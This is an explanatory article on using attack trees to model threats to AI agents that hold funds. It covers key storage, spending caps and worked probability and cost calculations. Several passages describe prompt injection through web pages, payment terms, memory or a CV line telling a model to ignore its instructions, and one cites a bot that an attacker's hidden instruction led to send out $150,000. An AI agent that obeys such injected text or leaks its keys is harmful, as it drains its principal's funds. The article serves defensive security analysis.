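# Attack trees for AI agents that hold funds

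## Agents that hold funds, and how an attack tree works

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. An agent that holds funds can make payments or blockchain transactions without a person approving each one. The person or organisation whose money it handles is the principal. An attack tree is a diagram that security analysts use to work out how an attacker could defeat a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it are below, each split into smaller steps until further splitting isn't useful.

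The most obvious way to steal from an agent that holds funds is to steal its signing key, the secret number that produces the signature a payment network accepts as authorization to move funds. An attacker could also, for example, take over the machine the agent runs on or give the agent false instructions. An attack tree lists these routes together and provides a way to compare them.

Software already makes many payments of this kind, though not necessarily all of them come from AI agents. *A402* (2026) reports more than 100 million payments over x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services, in the seven months after its launch in May 2025. These totaled about $24 million, or about 24 cents each. Counts vary. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), an announcement from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, gave a figure of over 50 million in February 2026.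 The amount an attacker could take depends on the wallet's balance and the limits around it, so the average payment is a poor guide to the possible loss.

### One payment, from request to settlement

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a person asking a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from the merchant Bean & Byte, for at most 25 dollars, by Friday. This purchase passes through every stage that matters later. The money is USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, and it moves on Base, a public blockchain.

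The agent contacts the merchant's server, which answers with the web status code 402 ("payment required") and terms that specify the network, token, recipient address and amount. The agent adds these terms to the model's input text, alongside the principal's request. The model's output is also text, in this case a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes the model, which generates candidate actions, from the agent software around it, which executes them. No money is at risk until that software makes the tool call.

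A policy engine may sit between the tool call and the signature. It is ordinary code outside the model that checks each transaction against fixed rules. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), such code can determine whether a recipient is on an approved list, whether the amount is under a cap and whether the principal permits that kind of asset. Deciding whether a permitted recipient is a sensible one to pay takes judgement, and the paper would leave such questions to anomaly thresholds and human escalation. Zhang and colleagues describe designs that enforce the rules outside the agent's own software, in a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), in the token's record of who may spend how much, or in the wallet.

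If the request passes, the wallet signs the payment. One kind of signed payment, the ERC-3009 authorisation, fixes the recipient, the amount and a window of time, and works only once. The agent returns it to the merchant, and a service called a facilitator verifies it and submits it to the blockchain on the merchant's behalf. The token contract then moves 25 USDC from the principal's address to the merchant's, a step called settlement. Afterwards someone still has to match the payment to the order, a stage that Zhang and colleagues call accounting.

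Two weak points are easy to miss here. First, the facilitator checks the signed payment against the merchant's terms but never receives the principal's limits, so a payment passes even if those terms name an impostor's address. Second, the signed object can permit more than the principal approved. Suppose the wallet instead signs a permit that names Bean & Byte as the spender, with a limit of 25 USDC and a Friday deadline. Every field matches the request, but the deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit. Once submitted, it creates an allowance with no end date and no fixed destination, so whoever controls the merchant's key next month could send the 25 USDC anywhere.

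In tests by You and colleagues, 1,680 signed objects broke the principal's terms, and 265 of them passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry and a check against a list of approved addresses. The team generated these objects itself, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often wallets sign such objects in practice.

Once settled, the transfer usually cannot be reversed. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding entries and never removing them. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) points out that nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without breaking the assumptions those computers rely on to agree. A bank can reverse a disputed card payment, but money sent on a blockchain comes back only if the recipient signs a new transfer, which a thief has no reason to do.

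The word "usually" allows for arrangements that delay the final step. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes x402 payments that go first into a shared escrow contract, which later releases the money to the provider in a separate transfer. Before that release, someone might still be able to stop the payment if the contract allows it. The delay doesn't help against an attacker who can choose the destination, because they would choose one without escrow.

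### Where the signing key can live

Algithami describes blockchain authority as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds the key controls the money, much as with cash. Much therefore depends on how the key is stored. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) is the most useful comparison. Its agents sign software changes and documents, not payments, but the storage problem is the same.

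| Where the key lives | What this keeps from the agent and its host | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file or environment variable | Nothing; any tool the agent calls can read the key | The key itself |
| Software vault | The stored copy, which sits behind an interface | The key in memory during use |
| Hardware keystore | The key at all times; software receives only signatures | The ability to request signatures |
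| Enclave | The key, in memory that the rest of the machine should be unable to read | The ability to request signatures, and any flaw in the enclave |
| Key split among several parties | The whole key, since no party holds all of it | The ability to request signatures, and theft of enough shares |

The plain file is the weakest because a tool that the agent calls normally runs with the agent's own privileges, so an attacker who can steer the tool calls can have a tool read the file and send the contents out. A vault is safer, but it still has to give the raw key to a server process for signing, and a copy of that process's memory contains the key. Some deployments put the key into an isolated container only at run time and never write it to disk. Sambrook and Sovio consider this an improvement with the same flaw, since a sufficiently privileged program can still read the memory.

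A hardware keystore is a device that holds a key and signs on request without releasing it. Software on the host gets a handle, a number that refers to the key and is useless outside the session. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, aims for a similar result using a protected area of an ordinary processor. In Coinbase's own account of its agent wallets, Reppel and Nickerson say that the wallets use enclaves, that the private keys never reach the agent's prompt or the model, and that the principal can cap spending per session and per transaction.

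Another method is to split the key among several parties, who compute each signature together from their shares, so the complete key never exists in one place. *Agent Wallets*, the documentation from USDC issuer Circle, describes a scheme with two shares, both required for every signature and neither visible to the agent. Circle also lets the principal set transfer limits, approved recipients and forbidden contracts for each wallet. Splitting the key can slow signing. MetaMask, a wallet maker, reports in its developer documentation that signing takes four to five seconds when the key is split among five computers, and gives this as a reason to prefer an enclave for agents. Its other reason is that a policy engine can run inside the enclave and restrict what the agent does. A five-second delay would hardly matter for the coffee buyer, but it might severely hamper a trading agent.

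The last three rows of the table are forms of hardened key management, in which neither the agent nor ordinary software on its host can read the signing key. All three still let the agent request signatures, which it needs to make payments, so an attacker who cannot read the key can still try to get the agent to use it. Sambrook and Sovio identify this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks an authority induces a component that legitimately has that authority to use it. The keystore signs whatever arrives through a valid session, and the hardware cannot distinguish a request that reflects the principal's wishes from one that an attacker planted in an email.

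### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The usual way to do that is injection, in which the agent takes an attacker's text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him. The recruiter regards that line as data, but the model predicts the next piece of text from all the text it receives, and nothing in that process separates the line from the recruiter's request.

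Database software once had a similar weakness, and its designers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix and recommends that designers limit what a misled model can do. Developers label untrusted passages or wrap them in markers, which makes attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that such labels don't create a hard security boundary. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a later survey of injection attacks, cites controlled measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate commands from data. For the shopping agent, the untrusted text includes the merchant's web page and the payment terms.

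### Attack trees

So there are at least two ways to the money, through the key and through the agent, and each has variants. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, popularised a notation for sorting out situations like this in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999). His first example is a physical safe. In outline, with small additions to fill in the branches that he mentions only in passing, the tree looks like this:

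- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later

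The root, at the top of the tree, is the attacker's goal. A leaf is a step that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst gives each leaf a probability, a cost or a rating. An OR node succeeds if any of its children succeeds, and an AND node succeeds only if all of them do. "Eavesdrop" is an AND node because listening in achieves nothing unless the owner also says the combination aloud. A path is a set of leaves that together achieve the root, but would fail to if any one of them were removed. This tree has nine leaves and eight paths. Seven paths are single leaves, and the eighth is the pair under "Eavesdrop".

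The simplest analysis marks each leaf possible or impossible and works up the tree. With the marks Schneier chose for illustration, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Assigning a cost to each leaf gives more information. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is the bribe, at $20,000. Suppose the defender gives the person who knows the combination a raise, and the bribe needed rises to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe then rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because another attack (hired thugs, Schneier presumes) is now the cheapest.

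### The rules of calculation

Let a node have n children with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ and costs to the attacker c₁ to cₙ. Then:

| Node | Probability of success, independent children | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AND | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ |
| OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | the smallest of c₁, …, cₙ |

The attacker fails at an OR node only if every child fails, so the OR rule for probability is to multiply the children's chances of failure and subtract the product from one. The analyst starts at the leaves and applies the rules node by node to get the value at the root.

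*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small example in which a thief wants a PIN code. He can steal the notebook in which the owner wrote it, with probability 0.07, or carry out a cryptographic attack whose two steps have probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The AND rule gives the cryptographic attack a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The OR rule then gives the root 1 − 0.93 × 0.9905, or about 0.079, which is the probability that a thief who tries both attacks gets the PIN. The paper reports 0.07 for the same tree because it calculates the probability of success for a thief who tries only the more likely attack.

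The notebook is the dominant path of this tree, meaning that it ranks first on a stated measure, in this case probability. The measure has to be stated because the most probable path may not be the cheapest for the attacker or the one that loses the victim the most money. Identifying the dominant path also shows where defence would help most. Perfect encryption would lower the thief's chance of success from 7.9% to 7%, while halving the risk to the notebook would lower it to about 4.4%.

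### What the rules assume

The probability rules come from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how machines break down. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the general forms. For AND, one multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first. This reduces to the simple product of the two probabilities only if the events are independent, and attack steps often aren't. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) mentions the attacker's skill as a common cause, since someone good enough to manage one step is more likely to manage the next. With this kind of dependence, the simple product understates the probability of success at an AND node, and the OR rule overstates it at an OR node. One remedy is to add skill to the model as a factor on which several steps depend.

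A leaf that appears in two places causes a different error. Suppose the root requires two sub-goals. Step a or step b achieves the first, and step b or step c achieves the second. Step a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. Working up from the leaves gives a cost of 2 for each sub-goal and 4 for the root. But step b achieves both sub-goals and the attacker pays for it only once, so the true cost is 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use this case to show why trees with shared leaves need another method. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. For small trees, one can simply list the paths and calculate the cost of each. Shared leaves matter for agents that hold funds because an attacker may be able to use a single compromised machine in several attacks at once.

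The cost rules also assume that the attacker knows the prices and chooses the cheapest route. Every result depends on the leaf values, and Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) remark in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* that reliable values for all the leaves are very hard to get in practice. They are even harder to get for paying agents, because the technology is so new. A ranking of paths that stays the same when the estimates change a lot therefore deserves more trust than any single number at the root.

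The arithmetic also can't reveal an attack that nobody thought of. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else, having them add any attacks they can think of, and repeating the process, possibly over several months.

His second example, PGP, a program for encrypting email, resembles the case of a well-guarded signing key. In 1999 people argued about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The tree showed that the choice hardly mattered, because an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or alter the program on the victim's disk far more easily than break the encryption. The same may be true of agents that hold funds once their keys are well guarded. It depends on how much the other attacks would cost, which has to be worked out with an attack tree for an agent's wallet.

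### STRIDE

Many organisations start from a checklist instead of a tree. STRIDE, which Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised at Microsoft in the 1990s, names six types of threat, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each with the security property it violates. Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, violates authentication. Tampering with data violates integrity. Repudiation, or denying an action one took, violates non-repudiation, the property that actions stay tied to whoever performed them. Information disclosure violates confidentiality. Denial of service, which Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* describes as overwhelming the system, violates availability. Elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions one should not have, violates authorisation. There are also versions of STRIDE for machine-learning systems. An analyst asks which of the six threats could happen to each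 part of a system. The resulting list sorts threats by type but does not show which ones an attacker would have to combine to reach the money, or at what cost.

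## A worked attack tree for an agent's wallet

An analyst drawing an attack tree for an agent's wallet first has to decide what counts as a loss. "An unauthorised transaction" is an ambiguous root, because people may call a payment authorised if it carries a valid signature, satisfies the policy engine's rules, or is what the principal wanted.

### Three meanings of "authorised"

Suppose the shopping agent still has orders to buy a coffee subscription from Bean & Byte for at most 25 dollars. A thief who has copied the key can transfer the whole balance from another computer. That transfer has a valid signature but bypasses the policy engine. Alternatively, instructions on a web page might lead the agent to buy a 25-dollar gift card from another approved merchant. This payment has a valid signature and satisfies the rules, but the principal never wanted it. Or the agent might buy the right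 subscription, with a payment that is authorised by all three tests, and Bean & Byte might keep the money without shipping any coffee.

American payment law also uses more than one meaning of "authorised". *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a consumer who gives an agent account credentials has presumptively authorised the agent's electronic transfers, even those that go beyond what the consumer intended. A wire transfer or commercial payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the order. This is close to the rule on a blockchain, where a valid signature is enough. Credit-card law would treat the coffee buyer better, because a cardholder can dispute goods that don't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

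Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, this definition suits a world in which a consumer either authorised a payment or did not. Instructions to an agent are often vaguer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) contrasts an order for two tickets to a particular concert, at up to $400 each, with an order for the regular groceries every Sunday. The grocery order gives the agent some discretion, and the limits of that discretion are open to argument.

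In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every preference the traveller selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could say that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, and the company that runs the agent could answer that nobody had mentioned that condition.

### Choosing the root

The root of this tree is "funds move against the principal's interest". If the root were "an unauthorised transaction", with "authorised" meaning validly signed or compliant with the policy, the tree would leave out harmful payments that follow the rules, and the calculation would give them no weight however common they are. "A transaction the principal did not want" would be better, but it would still leave out a payment the principal wanted to make for coffee that never ships.

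This root describes a bad outcome and does not require an attacker. *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) recommends an attacker's goal or a high-impact action as the root, but notes that some analysts start from a problematic state instead. There is good reason to do this for agents, because an agent's own error can cause serious harm during normal use, as *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) points out.

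*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two losses. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, when the stranger had asked for about $320. Reports described this as an error. In the second case, an attacker used a hidden instruction to get a bot to send out tokens worth about $150,000. If the tree's root required an attacker, the tree would leave out the larger loss. A spending cap or a list of approved recipients applies to both payments, and checking a payment against either one doesn't require establishing anyone's intent.

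The word "interest" makes this root vague, because in hindsight any investment that loses money was against the principal's interest. A workable test is whether the principal would have refused the payment if they had known the facts at the time. Under this test, buying a token that later falls in price isn't against the principal's interest, but buying one at a price the seller had already rigged is.

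Experiments need a definition of harm that is easier to measure. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested a guard that checks an agent's blockchain transactions. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, more than $1 went to the attacker's accounts or to an address where it was lost for good, or if one of the wallet's vaults changed owner. This definition doesn't refer to the policy, so a weak policy cannot make the results look better. But it would miss a mistaken payment to an innocent stranger.

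### The four branches

With that root, the tree looks like this:

- Funds move against the principal's interest (OR)
  - Key theft (OR)
    - Copy the key from storage or memory
    - Get the key from a backup, or from a person with access to it
    - Get the agent to reveal a key that it can read
    - Collect enough shares of a split key to sign alone
  - Environment compromise (OR)
    - Take over the agent's host
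    - Take over the dashboard where the principal sets the limits
    - Plant altered code in software that the agent depends on
    - Tamper with the connection between the agent and its model
  - Injection (AND)
    - The attacker's text reaches the agent (OR)
      - In a message
      - In content that the agent reads, such as a web page or payment terms
      - In the agent's stored memory
    - The agent obeys the text
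    - The policy engine permits the payment
  - Authorised-but-harmful operation (OR)
    - The other party takes the money and delivers nothing of value
    - The agent trades at a price that someone has manipulated
    - The agent makes a mistake that the rules allow

Some incidents fit more than one branch of the tree, so each is assigned to the first branch in the list that fits. An incident is key theft if the attacker obtains the key, whether from a backup or by tricking the agent into revealing it. It is environment compromise if the attacker controls a tool that the agent calls. If the attacker doesn't control the tool, but the tool returns a web page containing the attacker's instructions, the incident is injection. A purchase based on fake reviews that only make a bad merchant look good belongs in the last branch, because the reviews contain no instructions.

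Environment compromise covers attacks that need different defences. In *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a tool that feeds the agent false data from a tool that changes the transaction after the agent has made a sound decision. Checking the data against other sources helps against false data, but detecting an altered transaction requires comparing what the wallet is about to sign with what the agent decided.

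Only the injection branch has an AND at the top, because the attacker needs all three of its conditions to be met. A thief with the key can bypass the policy engine if it checks transactions before they are signed, since the thief can sign elsewhere.

### Numbers for the tree

All the numbers below are invented for illustration. The wallet holds $100,000. A policy engine on the agent's host limits spending to $2,000 a day, and the principal takes three days to notice that something is wrong. Each branch counts as a single path in the arithmetic.

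| Branch | Probability per year | Cost to the attacker | Money at risk | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft, readable key | 0.20 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Key theft, hardened key | 0.01 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Environment compromise | 0.05 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Injection | 0.075 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $450 |
| Authorised-but-harmful operation | 0.04 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $240 |

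### Probability

The injection figure comes from three leaves. The probability that the attacker's text reaches the agent during the year is 0.5. If it does, the agent obeys with probability 0.3, and if the agent obeys, the policy engine permits the payment with probability 0.5. The product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps, so the product is correct even if the steps depend on one another.

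The 0.3 is a yearly figure, while an attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, 36 attempts would give the attacker a chance of about 30%, and 72 attempts about 52%. A low success rate in an experiment therefore doesn't guarantee a low figure for the leaf, especially if an attacker can easily make many attempts.

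With a readable key, the OR rule gives the root a probability of

1 − (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.925 × 0.96) ≈ 0.325.

Key theft is by far the most likely path. Hardening the key raises the probability that it isn't stolen from 0.80 to 0.99, which lowers the probability at the root to about 0.165. This removes 95% of the risk of key theft and about half of the total risk.

Further work on the key would achieve little. Even if nobody could steal the key, the root would still be 0.156. Halving any one of the three injection leaves, with the key only hardened, would lower the root to about 0.131, a reduction about four times as large as a perfect key would give.

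Injection is now the dominant path, but its 0.075 is less than half of the root's value. The other branches still contribute substantially to the total, which is why Van hamme and colleagues look at both the easiest path and all the feasible paths together.

Injection is also only slightly more probable than environment compromise. The order would reverse if the chance that the agent obeys fell from 0.3 to below 0.2. Such estimates are uncertain, so an analyst should not put much weight on which of the two ranks higher.

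If the branch figures are right, hardening reduces the risk however the four branches are related. They may not be independent, since a wallet with a large, publicly visible balance could attract every kind of attack at once. But the probability at the root is always at least that of the largest branch and at most the sum of all four. That puts it between 0.20 and 0.365 with a readable key and between 0.075 and 0.175 with a hardened key, and these ranges don't overlap.

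### Cost to the attacker

The $4,000 for injection is the total cost of its three steps, which might be $500 to put the text where the agent will read it, $3,000 to find wording that works, and $500 to find out which payments the policy engine permits.

When the key is readable, the cheapest path is key theft, which costs $2,000. Hardening makes key theft a hundred times as expensive, but the attacker switches to injection, so the cost of the cheapest path rises only to $4,000. The same thing happened with Schneier's safe after the raise.

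The attacker would switch paths again after the next improvement. However much the defender spent on stopping injection, the cheapest attack would cost no more than $10,000 unless the environment also became harder to compromise. The limit would then be $15,000, the cost of an authorised-but-harmful operation.

These figures depend on who the attacker is. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on secure servers, notes that such cost estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for each task, and that time estimates may be more useful for a skilled attacker who works alone. An employee of the company that hosts the agent might be able to compromise the environment for almost nothing. A merchant whose pages the agent already reads doesn't need to pay to place text there. The agent's own mistakes cost an attacker nothing, so this measure doesn't cover them.

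The cheapest attack isn't always the most profitable. Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than the contents of the safe are worth, and the same comparison works for the wallet. Suppose each attack succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. Injection costs $4,000 and brings in at most $6,000, while environment compromise costs $10,000 and brings in $100,000. An attacker with $10,000 who wanted a profit would choose the environment. Stealing a hardened key would cost $200,000 for a balance of $100,000, and a $15,000 fraud could take only $6,000, so both would lose money.

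That conclusion holds for a single wallet, but the same text on a web page may work on many agents, and the attacker has to find the wording only once. If it worked on ten wallets like this one, injection could bring in $60,000 for little more than the original $4,000. The fraud would become profitable with three victims. A principal who counts on being too small a target should ask how many other wallets have the same set-up.

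### Expected loss and the spending cap

Expected loss is the probability of a path multiplied by the money it puts at risk. For payments that the policy engine controls, the most that can leave the wallet is

the smaller of (balance) and (cap per day × days until someone stops the payments).

Here the figure is 3 × $2,000 = $6,000. It applies to injection and to authorised-but-harmful operations, because in both cases the payments go through the policy engine. A thief with the key can bypass the engine and take all $100,000. An attacker who takes over the host can also take the full amount. This attacker can't extract the hardened key, but can switch off the policy engine, which runs on the same machine, and then request enough signatures to empty the wallet.

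With a readable key, the expected losses on the four branches add up to $25,690 a year, of which $20,000 comes from key theft. Hardening cuts the total by about three quarters, to $6,690, although it only halves the probability of losing anything. The expected loss falls by more because key theft is one of the attacks that can empty the wallet.

The ranking also changes. Environment compromise now has the largest expected loss, $5,000 against $450 for injection, although injection is still the most probable path and the cheapest. This change is due entirely to the cap. Without it, injection would put the whole balance at risk, with an expected loss of $7,500.

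The daily cap limits the total loss only if someone notices the theft. At $2,000 a day, injection would overtake environment compromise if the payments continued for 34 days, and the wallet would be empty after 50. An attacker who can keep the payments looking ordinary may well prefer to take the money slowly.

Ghosh tested a limit of this kind. In one family of attacks, a misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps through a trading pool that skimmed about 1.8% from each, which was within the rule for single transactions. A $5,000 budget for the whole session kept the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in the nine variants in which swaps went through. Without the guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. Enforcing the rule for single transactions could not have stopped this, so a limit has to be cumulative to bound the attacker's total gain.

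Even a cumulative limit can leave gaps. Ghosh's budget resets each session, so an attacker who can continue into a new one gets another $5,000. Ghosh also notes that the guard does not cover permits and other signatures that agents produce without sending a transaction. A permit like the one in the coffee example could let money leave later without counting towards the cap.

Overlapping policies can also weaken a cap. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the policy engine approves a payment if it passes all eight checks under any one policy, so the most permissive policy that applies sets the limit. If the principal adds an emergency policy with a daily limit of $20,000 and forgets to restrict when it applies, the bound over three days rises from $6,000 to $60,000. The expected loss from injection rises from $450 to $4,500, almost as high as that from environment compromise.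 *AESP* requires a person to approve any change that broadens the agent's permissions, but this helps only if that person remembers how the policies combine.

The engine must also count signed payments that haven't reached the blockchain. Otherwise an agent could collect many signed payments, each within the limit, and send them all at once. *AESP* sets the amount aside before signing and does not release it once the signed transaction has left, because the agent could still send that transaction.

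A tighter cap reduces the loss but also blocks legitimate payments. When Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, the budget blocked nine of the 200, because ordinary fees and price movements also count as losses. All nine were in three of the sessions, after 23 or more transactions. This would be a nuisance for a shopping agent, but a trading agent might need a budget that grows with its trading volume, as Ghosh suggests. An attacker who can make the agent trade more could then also raise the limit. A spending cap also doesn't prevent harms that don't involve money leaving the wallet.

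The right measure depends on the principal. Someone who could easily absorb a loss of $6,000 but not one of $100,000 should mostly care about expected loss, or simply about the paths that can empty the wallet. A company that runs thousands of small wallets might care more about the number of incidents, because each one means an angry customer and an investigation, and it would then rank injection first.

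Some of the rankings are also more sensitive than others to errors in the estimates. Injection leads on probability by a factor of 1.5 and on cost by a factor of 2.5. Environment compromise has five times the expected loss of key theft and eleven times that of injection. The probability estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking by expected loss, but moving the policy engine could change it.

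### Where the branches meet

The calculations so far treat the branches as separate, but the branches share steps. The most important of these involve the readable key and the agent's host.

If the agent can read the key, injection can lead to key theft, so the leaves "the text reaches the agent" and "the agent obeys" belong under key theft as well as under injection. Mao and colleagues distinguish injected text that causes a payment from injected text that gets past the key's protection, and conclude that the key must be kept strictly apart from the model.

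Suppose that half of the texts that the agent obeys could get the key out. The agent obeys such a text with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so this route has a probability of 0.075. It is one part of the 0.20 for key theft, and the other routes together account for about 0.135. An obeyed text now fails only if the policy engine blocks the payment and the key also stays put. If those are independent, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The root becomes

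1 − (0.865 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.75) × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 0.300.

The simple calculation gave 0.325 because it treated the two consequences of one obeyed text as independent events. Correcting this slightly reduces the benefit of hardening as measured by probability, from 0.160 to 0.135, but the effect on the loss is more important. An obeyed text that gets the key out puts $100,000 at risk, for an expected loss of $7,500 a year, compared with $450 when the key is out of reach. Key hardening therefore also defends against injection, because although the agent is no less likely to obey, the spending cap still limits what the attacker can take.

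The policy engine has a similar problem, since it falls with the host if it runs there. To see how much this matters, take a hardened key and ask how likely it is that an attacker gets past the cap without stealing the key:

- Empty the wallet without the key (AND)
  - Get payment requests to the wallet (OR)
    - The agent obeys injected text: 0.15
    - Host compromise: 0.05
  - Get past the cap (OR)
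    - The limits contain a mistake: 0.02
    - Host compromise: 0.05

For simplicity, the only environment compromise considered here is host compromise. The 2% chance of a mistake in the limits, such as the forgotten emergency policy, is a new assumption.

Working up from the leaves, we get a probability of 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.1925 for the first sub-goal and 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069 for the second. The AND rule multiplies them to give about 0.013. But an attacker who controls the host needs nothing else, and the probability of gaining that control is 0.05, so 0.013 is too low.

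The way to correct it is to condition on the shared leaf, by working out the result once with the host compromised and once without, and weighting the two by their probabilities:

- If the attacker has compromised the host (probability 0.05), both sub-goals succeed, so the result is 1.
- If not (probability 0.95), the attacker needs the agent to obey and the limits to contain a mistake, so the result is 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003.

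The total is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.003 ≈ 0.053. The simple calculation was too low by a factor of four because it treated a single host compromise as two independent events, one that sends the requests and one that removes the cap. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues automate this method by splitting on one leaf after another and storing the results in a binary decision diagram, a graph that combines cases with the same outcome.

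Suppose the defender moves the policy engine to a separate machine that the attacker cannot reach from the host. Host compromise no longer gets past the cap, so that leaf disappears from the second sub-goal. The probability of emptying the wallet falls by a factor of about 14, to 0.1925 × 0.02, or about 0.004. An analyst who trusted the simple calculation would have expected it to fall only from 0.013 to 0.004, and might have decided that a separate machine wasn't worth the trouble.

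This supports the advice in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* to put hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. The closest place is the blockchain account itself, where a smart contract can reject any payment over the cap, whoever signs it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes that limits on the blockchain are easier to enforce but can be rigid, expensive and too public for an institution's policies. Ghosh's guard also enforces its conditions in a smart-contract wallet, but its guarantee fails if the agent holds the key and can call the wallet's unguarded function, because the agent can then bypass those conditions.

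With a hardened key and the original figures, where the limits have no mistakes, the expected loss per year depends on the place of the cap as follows:

| Where the cap applies | Key theft | Environment compromise | Injection | Authorised-but-harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the agent's host | $1,000 | $5,000 | $450 | $240 | $6,690 |
| On a separate machine, before signing | $1,000 | $300 | $450 | $240 | $1,990 |
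| In the blockchain account | $60 | $300 | $450 | $240 | $1,050 |

The dominant path differs in every row. With the cap on a separate machine, key theft has the largest expected loss even though it happens only once in a hundred years, because it is the only remaining way to take everything. With the cap in the account, a stolen key is worth only $6,000 to the thief, as long as the key cannot change the cap. Injection is then the most likely attack, the cheapest for the attacker and the one with the largest expected loss.

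The last two rows also assume that no attacker can raise the cap. This is a strong assumption, because the dashboard where the principal sets the cap is part of the agent's environment. If a fifth of environment compromises reached the dashboard and removed the cap, the expected loss from environment compromise would be 0.05 × (0.2 × $100,000 + 0.8 × $6,000) = $1,240 a year, and environment compromise would again be the dominant path in both rows.

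## Published attack-path analyses of AI agents

The wallet's tree uses invented figures because nobody has measured most of the real ones. Analysts who study actual agent designs have the same problem. Some rate each step on a coarse scale, while others borrow success rates from experiments or estimate them with software. Their work gives little basis for exact probabilities, but it helps show which defences block an attack entirely and which block only one of several routes to the same result.

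### How MATRA works

Van hamme and colleagues illustrate their proposed method, MATRA, with a detailed worked example. A developer who runs an online booking service alone uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as an assistant and sends it instructions over the messaging app Telegram. The agent can run commands, browse the web, edit files, query the customer database and answer support emails, all without asking for confirmation.

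The analysis has four stages. In the first, system analysis, the analyst maps how data moves through the system, marks where it crosses from untrusted to trusted parts, and lists the assets. The booking service has seven assets, including the database and the agent's credentials.

The next step is impact assessment, in which the owner rates the harm that would follow if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The analyst also decides which threat sources have a motive and a way in, which in this example are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Eight of the example's nine impact scenarios have high impact.

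The analyst then builds a four-level attack tree for each impact scenario, with the scenario as the root. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, then the techniques that could achieve each objective, and finally the vectors, which are techniques applied to a particular part of this system. For example, injection through a support email is a vector for the technique of injection through content.

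Risk quantification comes last. For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill required and judges how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table turns these two ratings into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. The likelihood of the whole scenario is

the minimum, over all objectives, of the highest likelihood among the vectors for that objective.

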